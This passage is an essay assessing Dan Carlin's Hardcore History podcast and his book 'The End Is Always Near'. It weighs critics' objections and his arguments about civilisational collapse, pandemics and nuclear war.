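A history teacher writing for Bunk, an American history website, reported that students named Carlin's show among the podcasts that had got them interested in the past. This is one teacher's account, and neither it nor Amidon's article measures whether students who listen understand history better.

### What the critics say, and how Carlin might reply

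Graydon Tunstall, a First World War specialist, praised the depth of "Blueprint for Armageddon" but said Carlin's account of the Somme missed "major points", such as how the terrain affected the armies. Carlin generally answers complaints about omissions by saying that nobody can publish a 15,000-page history book. Every historian does have to leave things out, and this changes the picture even when nobody intends it to, but that doesn't justify any particular omission. Terrain affected how men attacked and what they suffered, so it belonged in the series even by Carlin's own standard of following individual soldiers.

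The historian Leif Jerram praised Carlin's ability to turn a complicated record into a digestible story, but objected that the show lacks the substantive questions of a proper historical investigation. Carlin's spines are questions, but no amount of research could settle most of them. One is whether people can live with nuclear weapons for ever. Although that is worth asking, a historian would more likely ask something narrower, such as why a government adopted a certain nuclear strategy in a certain year, because documents might answer it.

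Carlin sometimes argues for a conclusion, though he may present it as background. In "Supernova in the East" he keeps coming back to Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer who didn't surrender until 1974 because he took reports of the war's end for enemy propaganda. Carlin uses him to show that people choose among the options they can see. He then applies this to the atomic bomb, saying that critics who ignore the context judge the American government on "a moral choice that never really existed". His general point about choice is persuasive, but his claim about the bomb takes a side in a long dispute. Historians disagree about what alternatives American leaders had and how seriously they considered them, and the context Carlin describes is evidence on those questions but doesn't settle them. He has at least kept working on the subject, which he had already discussed in two earlier episodes.

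Carlin's comparisons can also suggest an answer to a question he seems only to be asking. He compared Emperor Hirohito to Bruce Banner, the mild Marvel Comics scientist who turns into the Hulk when angry, and wondered what might have happened if something had roused the emperor to act. As Garwood-Bish says, readers know that Banner can become the Hulk, but nobody knows whether Hirohito could have taken control of Japan. The comparison makes it easy to assume that he could.

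The weakest history that Garwood-Bish discusses is in "Suffer the Children", a 2009 episode on whether brutal child-rearing helps explain the brutality of the past. Carlin drew on psychohistory, which applies psychological theories to whole societies and has attracted a lot of scepticism. He warned listeners that it was "a fringe sort of side" to the debate and said he found some of the claims about mass infanticide hard to believe. But he also read out an Italian priest's report from 1527 of latrines that resounded with the cries of children, which people will probably remember longer than his warning.

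Speaking without a script also lets small errors through. In "Blueprint" IV, Carlin says the British walked away from Gallipoli "after a couple of months", although the land campaign lasted more than eight. The error doesn't affect his point about the losses, but a fact-checker with a script would have caught it.

A fan of the show complained on Ferriss's website about its "near constant focus on military history", and Carlin has said he is almost ashamed of how much of his work is military. He defends this by saying that war is how he gets into a subject. As a boy he cared about Native American warriors, not pottery, but he ended up learning about the pottery to understand the world the warriors were fighting for. "Supernova" is a good example, since he spends much of its first four and a half hours on Japanese politics, social hierarchy and ideas about race. But the defence works better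 for a single series than for the whole show, because if he chooses societies for their wars, he will seldom cover peaceful ones.

### Does "not a historian" answer the critics?

On 28 June 2014, the centenary of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination, Carlin went on *CBS This Morning* in a baseball cap to explain why the killing mattered, and he opened by comparing it to John F. Kennedy's. Writing on MediaCommons, a site for media scholars, Salvati found Carlin's modesty odd and asked whether a professional broadcaster with a history degree was really an amateur. One commenter thought Carlin was simply a historian, since Catherine Macaulay, Churchill and Shelby Foote had earned the name by writing history well rather than through their degrees.

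Garwood-Bish compares Carlin to Barbara Tuchman, whose 1962 book *The Guns of August* sold widely and annoyed many professional historians. The historian Sidney Fay said Tuchman had "got the history wrong" but that historians needed to write like her or go out of business. Tuchman's critics judged her book by whether it was right, and calling herself a fan would have made little difference. Carlin should be judged the same way, because he makes claims about what happened and why, and many listeners will never hear another account of the Eastern Front or the Mongols.

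Carlin's disclaimer that he is "not a historian" has some value, because it is honest about his training and sends people to better sources. A history professor once told him that the problem was less with him than with his imitators, because not everyone approaches it the same way. But the disclaimer applies equally to everything he says, from the casualty figures to the latrines, so it can't help a listener decide which parts to doubt. His specific warnings are more useful. Before repeating the famous story in "Blueprint" IV of German generals describing British soldiers as lions led by donkeys, he says that it "may or may not have happened".

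## What does The End Is Always Near argue, and how has it held up?

Harper published Carlin's first book, *The End Is Always Near*, on 29 October 2019. The American subtitle is *Apocalyptic Moments, from the Bronze Age Collapse to Nuclear Near Misses*, and the British subtitle is *Humanity vs the Apocalypse, from the Bronze Age to Today*. Amazon lists the American hardcover at 288 pages.

Carlin found the subject of The End Is Always Near by looking back over his past work. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast, that people had approached him about doing a book and asked what he wanted to talk about. According to Big Think, his editors suggested that he lay out all his work on a playroom floor and look for what it had in common. He never listens to his old shows, because he would want to redo them all. Seeing them together was like taking an inkblot test, and he found that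 he was "inordinately interested in the fall of civilizations".

Much of the book reuses material from the podcast. A long-time fan of the show wrote on Goodreads that every chapter was essentially a reworked episode. The second chapter has the same title as "Suffer the Children", the 2009 episode on child-rearing.

In *The End Is Always Near*, Carlin (2019) begins by asking whether modern civilisation will ever fall and leave its cities in ruins. He also asks whether a plague could again kill a large share of the population, and whether the great powers will fight another major war. He thinks these questions all come down to one: "Will things keep happening as they always have, or won't they?" If they do, New York will one day be a ruin, like most cities that have ever existed; otherwise, modern civilisation will be the first to escape that fate.

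This is a good way to unsettle readers who find collapse unbelievable, because the alternative has never happened either. But it oversimplifies the choice. Some cities burned in a day, others shrank over centuries, and people never stopped living in Rome. A modern society could suffer something much milder than the disasters in the book and still not escape the pattern entirely.

### Hard times and hard people

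In the first chapter, Carlin asks whether tough times make tougher people. Historians from ancient Greece to the mid-twentieth century often thought so, and they blamed the fall of nations on comfort. Modern historians have mostly dropped the idea, partly because nobody can measure toughness. Carlin accepts this but thinks it "strange to assign no value to it at all".

Carlin imagines the United States fighting a copy of itself, with the same population, wealth and weapons, except that the people on the other side are our grandparents, who lived through the Depression before they fought the Second World War. Nearly 7,000 Americans died in 36 days at Iwo Jima, whereas a great power today might lose a few dozen people in a single incident. Carlin suggests that a tough generation may simply contain more tough people, and supposes that seven in ten of that generation were tough, against two in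 ten of Generation X. He made these numbers up as an illustration, and says it would be strange to try to measure toughness.

The imaginary war can't show that toughness matters much, because Carlin has removed every other difference between the two sides, and real armies differ in many ways. He cites the German military historian Hans Delbrück, who believed that "barbarians" were fiercer than Romans man for man but that the Romans made up for it with drill and organisation, in which case the tougher side lost. Hardship also kills people, so the survivors can look tough even if it made nobody stronger.

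On *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, Carlin said he put toughness first to establish how people might respond to the disasters later in the book. He also said that "toughness matches the times", giving the example of someone holding down a job or two while caring for a small child and a disabled parent. This is a more sensible idea of toughness than Sparta's, but it makes the old theory that societies fall because they go soft harder to support, since a society can be tough in so many ways.

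The chapter "Suffer the Children" is about what widespread childhood trauma does to a society. Carlin told Harbinger that some Anglo-Saxon adults beat children to make them remember an important event. Milam (2024) reports in *Book Review* that Carlin admits psychohistory is shaky and suggests that children who knew nothing else may not have been traumatised as modern children would be. The caution is reasonable, but it weakens the chapter, since modern knowledge of trauma may then be of little use in understanding the societies he describes.

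Air Mail's reviewer of *The End Is Always Near* (2019) doubted that anyone could ask the questions in these two chapters "in any meaningful way". That goes too far for the question about toughness, because a historian could ask whether soldiers who grew up poor deserted less often than others in the same army, and might find records that answered it. But Carlin asks about whole societies, which differ in far too many other ways for a similar comparison.

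### Why did the Bronze Age end?

In the decades around 1200 BC, several kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed. The Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, disappeared, and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned. Carlin's third chapter, "The End of the World as They Knew It", is about how this happened.

The oldest explanation for the collapse is attacks by the Sea Peoples, raiders described in Egyptian inscriptions. But the archaeologist Eric Cline told World History Encyclopedia that they can't be the only cause, because inland empires such as Assyria and Babylonia also declined. There is also evidence of drought, famine, earthquakes and internal rebellion. Cline thinks a "perfect storm" of these troubles brought the kingdoms down.

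Carlin doesn't settle on a cause. Clemens explains why in a *BookMark* review for a Pennsylvania public radio station. Archaeologists who find signs of destruction may not be able to tell whether a foreign army or a peasant uprising was responsible. Either can leave a burned palace, as can an earthquake that knocks over lamps and hearths.

The causes are also hard to separate because each can produce the others. A drought ruins the harvest, and hungry people rebel or leave. Some who leave become raiders. The raids stop ships carrying grain and the tin needed for bronze, and a palace that depends on trade can no longer feed its soldiers. One historian could call this a climate disaster, and another could call the same events an invasion. To choose between them, they would need to know what came first in each place, but archaeologists can rarely date a destruction to the year.

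Carlin's caution has held up. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a post on the historian Bret Devereaux's blog, still describes the causes as substantially uncertain and notes that new digs or clay tablets can change historians' understanding. Some theories are still better than others, since one that relies only on raiders from the sea has to explain the trouble inland.

This uncertainty makes it harder to support Carlin's warning that "a modern version of the Bronze Age collapse could happen to us". The Bronze Age collapse shows that rich, literate states that trade with each other can fail at about the same time. But if nobody knows why they failed, nobody can check whether the modern world has the same weakness or use the comparison to estimate how likely a repeat is.

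Carlin does see one difference from the end of the Bronze Age, when, he writes, there was no other society "to pick up the pieces or keep the lights on". He thinks today's globalised world could absorb the shock of an American collapse. Milam disagrees, and argues that so many of the world's connections run through the United States that its fall would do damage everywhere, and that other powers might compete dangerously to replace it.

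The Bronze Age partly supports both of them. The kingdoms relied on each other's trade, which may be why so many of them fell together. But some people did recover. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a review of Cline's later book, says that Phoenician sea traders profited from the chaos. Shang China was also flourishing, but it was too far away to help. Trade can both spread a disaster and speed up the recovery, so Carlin was too confident that globalisation would limit the damage.

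Carlin has since become more tentative. In *Hardcore History's Dan Carlin*, a March 2024 interview with Gillespie for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he discussed whether progress can go backwards. He wondered whether Rome would have lost less if it had been in contact with the rest of the world, with "a China to relight the pilot lights", but added, "I don't know."

### Assyria and Rome

The fourth chapter, "Judgment at Nineveh", is about the fall of Assyria, which had survived the Bronze Age collapse and later built an empire that dominated the Near East. A coalition that included the Medes and Babylonians sacked Nineveh, the capital, in 612 BC, less than a generation after the death of Ashurbanipal, the last great Assyrian king. Clemens concluded from the chapter that big changes can come with "terrifying and unexpected swiftness".

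Carlin compares Assyria to today's global superpower, which he says could also implode and leave a power vacuum. The comparison is loose, since Assyria's enemies could march to its capital and no neighbour of the United States is likely to invade. The Soviet Union would be a closer example, since it was a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons and broke up in 1991 without being invaded.

In the fifth chapter, "The Barbarian Life Cycle", Carlin asks whether Rome really fell. Many of the barbarians had already adopted Roman ways, and the Senate continued under their rule. Some citizens welcomed the barbarians, expecting to escape heavy Roman taxes. The eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years, and its people called themselves Romans. Carlin considers whether the west simply became more decentralised, "with a more Germanic flair".

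This is a useful check on the rest of the book because it shows that a state can end while many of its people and institutions carry on. But Carlin still thinks the change did harm. He told Gillespie that after the empire ended, people could no longer replace its crumbling aqueducts.

### Epidemics before and after COVID-19

The sixth chapter, "A Pandemic Prologue?", covers the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and other epidemics. Carlin thinks most people in rich countries have little idea how disease shaped life before modern medicine. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline, had six siblings, all of whom died in infancy. Carlin asks whether a disease could again kill a large percentage of the population, and in the preface he warns that a pandemic "could easily arise".

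COVID-19 spread around the world within months of the book's publication. Lifeaudio's *Why Dan Carlin Believes That The End is Always Near* (2020), an April podcast episode, introduced Carlin as someone who didn't think the crisis was unprecedented. He later refused to take credit for predicting it, telling Gillespie that he had been "one of the last people on the bandwagon", after others had spent years warning about avian flu and other near misses.

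Carlin was also lucky with the publication date. He takes as long as he likes over a podcast, but his publisher pushed him to finish the book and he felt rushed. He said that if he had set the schedule, the book would have come out two months after COVID hit and "that whole chapter would've been ruined".

*Reason* advertised the interview as covering how Carlin would update the book, but in the published version he talks about the timing and doesn't name anything he would change. He could add plenty about COVID. Milam puts the deaths at more than seven million, about a tenth of one per cent of the world's population. Even estimates a few times higher fall far short of the plague Carlin imagines in the first chapter, which kills a quarter of humanity. So the pandemic showed he was right about the danger of a new disease, but it didn't test whether a modern society could survive one as deadly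 as the Black Death.

The pandemic provided evidence that Carlin did not have in 2019. Scientists developed vaccines within a year, which no medieval city could have done. Milam, who thought the pandemic might show civilisation "tumbling over the precipice", took some hope from the people who invented the vaccines.

### Can people live with nuclear weapons?

Carlin's last two chapters are "The Quick and the Dead", on the nuclear age, and "The Road to Hell", on the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The nuclear argument is the strongest use of his either/or question. Great powers have always fought large wars. Either they have now stopped for good, or they will eventually fight one with nuclear weapons. Carlin told *Big Think* that he found both outcomes almost inconceivable.

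Learning to manage existing weapons also doesn't end the danger. Carlin asked Gillespie, "what happens when you invent the next most powerful weapons system after that?" Elsewhere in the interview he mentioned an article about combining drone swarms with future artificial intelligence, which might make a $13 billion aircraft carrier too vulnerable to use.

Carlin also worries about who controls nuclear weapons. An American president can order an attack that kills millions, a power that Genghis Khan never had and that the country's founders could not have imagined. The years from 1945 to 1949 offer some hope. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one, but the government decided against it. Milam found this reassuring. But the Soviet Union couldn't have answered with nuclear weapons, and the Americans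 had much more time to think than two leaders would have if each believed the other's missiles were already on the way.

A simple calculation, though not one Carlin makes, shows why his argument is serious. If the chance of nuclear war is one per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. For two centuries it is about 13 per cent. The absence of nuclear war so far doesn't rule out a risk of this size, because the chance of getting from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 without one would still have been 46 per cent.

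But this assumes that the risk stays the same. If it started at one per cent and halved every ten years, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82 per cent. People have to keep reducing the risk faster than new weapons and rivalries increase it, but they don't have to reach perfect safety straight away. Carlin doubts that they can keep reducing it indefinitely.

History can't settle the matter, because the great powers that fought before 1945 could hope to gain something by winning. Nuclear weapons may have prevented war by making victory worthless, in which case the earlier record is a poor guide. Carlin, however, thinks 70 years is a short time. He told Gillespie that the dominance of two superpowers was temporary, and that the world is returning to something like the period before the world wars, when there were between four and six major powers. That would make the problem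 harder, because six powers form fifteen pairs that could go to war, while two form only one.

"The Road to Hell" relies less on analogy. It examines how governments that had been horrified by attacks on civilians came to see them as justified. In September 1939 Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the countries at war not to bomb civilians. In March 1945 American planes burned much of Tokyo, and that August they dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Milam, Carlin's explanation is that total war gradually wears away people's ethical limits.

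This change is well documented and happened within six years, under largely the same leaders. It also bears on the nuclear question, since any safeguard depends on people who may think differently after several years of war. Telling the story this way can make each step look unavoidable, but the leaders had heard the case against what they were doing. The Anglican bishop George Bell, for example, criticised the bombing of German cities in a 1944 speech in the House of Lords.

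### Reviews and Carlin's defence

HarperReach's publisher page, *The End Is Always Near*, calls the book a New York Times bestseller. The book wasn't in the top five of The New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2019) for 17 November. The audiobook was tenth in Publishers Weekly's *Apple Books US Bestseller List* (2019) for 3 November. About 69 per cent of nearly 14,000 ratings on *Goodreads* are four or five stars, though many of the readers were probably already fans of Carlin.

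The Associated Press reviewer (2019) called *The End Is Always Near* "pretty much like a print version of his podcast" and thought it might hold the record for footnotes in a non-academic book. The reviewer also praised Carlin for giving readers a sense of how "culturally alien" people in the past were. *Air Mail*'s reviewer agreed that the book resembles the podcast, but thought that Carlin's digressions and hypotheticals work better aloud, because a reader has time to stop and wonder where the argument is going. *Big Think*'s reviewer didn't mind the lack of conclusions and wanted the book in history classes across the country.

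Carlin had already conceded much of the criticism in his preface. He calls the book "a collection of loosely connected vignettes" and says, "I have no argument." As a storyteller, he wants to show what it is like to live through a collapse, which can affect people in ways that graphs and data don't. He also thinks hearing how often disasters have happened makes future ones easier to believe. A history professor once told him that you can learn about a hot stove by touching it or by listening to people who have.

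This is a good defence of the chapters on bombing and disease, where people left accounts of what happened to them and the causes are fairly clear. It is less convincing for the Bronze Age, because nobody is sure what destroyed the Hittites.

The book does make something of an argument through its choice of examples. Carlin drew them from years of shows about catastrophes, and a reader who sees one collapse after another will naturally expect more. A fair test of that expectation would also include societies that survived droughts, plagues or dangerous neighbours.

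In 2024 Carlin went further and guessed that the odds might be 70 to 30 against "wonderful things continuing". He reasoned that Americans live in one of the best times and places in history, so a change is more likely to make things worse. That would follow if their good fortune were mostly luck, but less clearly if it comes from things like vaccines and clean water, which people know how to make and have strong reasons to keep.

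Carlin answers that people can lose knowledge too. He admires *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited, and was struck by Bostrom's definition of an existential threat. It includes disasters that leave survivors but permanently reduce what humanity can do, such as a nuclear war after which nobody ever manages to return to the moon.

Carlin was more careful about what history can prove. He told Gillespie that "the past is there to teach us what can happen", and objected to the claim that Hitler's behaviour after the 1938 Munich agreement shows that appeasing a dictator never works, because dictators and circumstances differ. Empires also differ, which is a good reason not to treat Assyria or Rome as a forecast for the United States.
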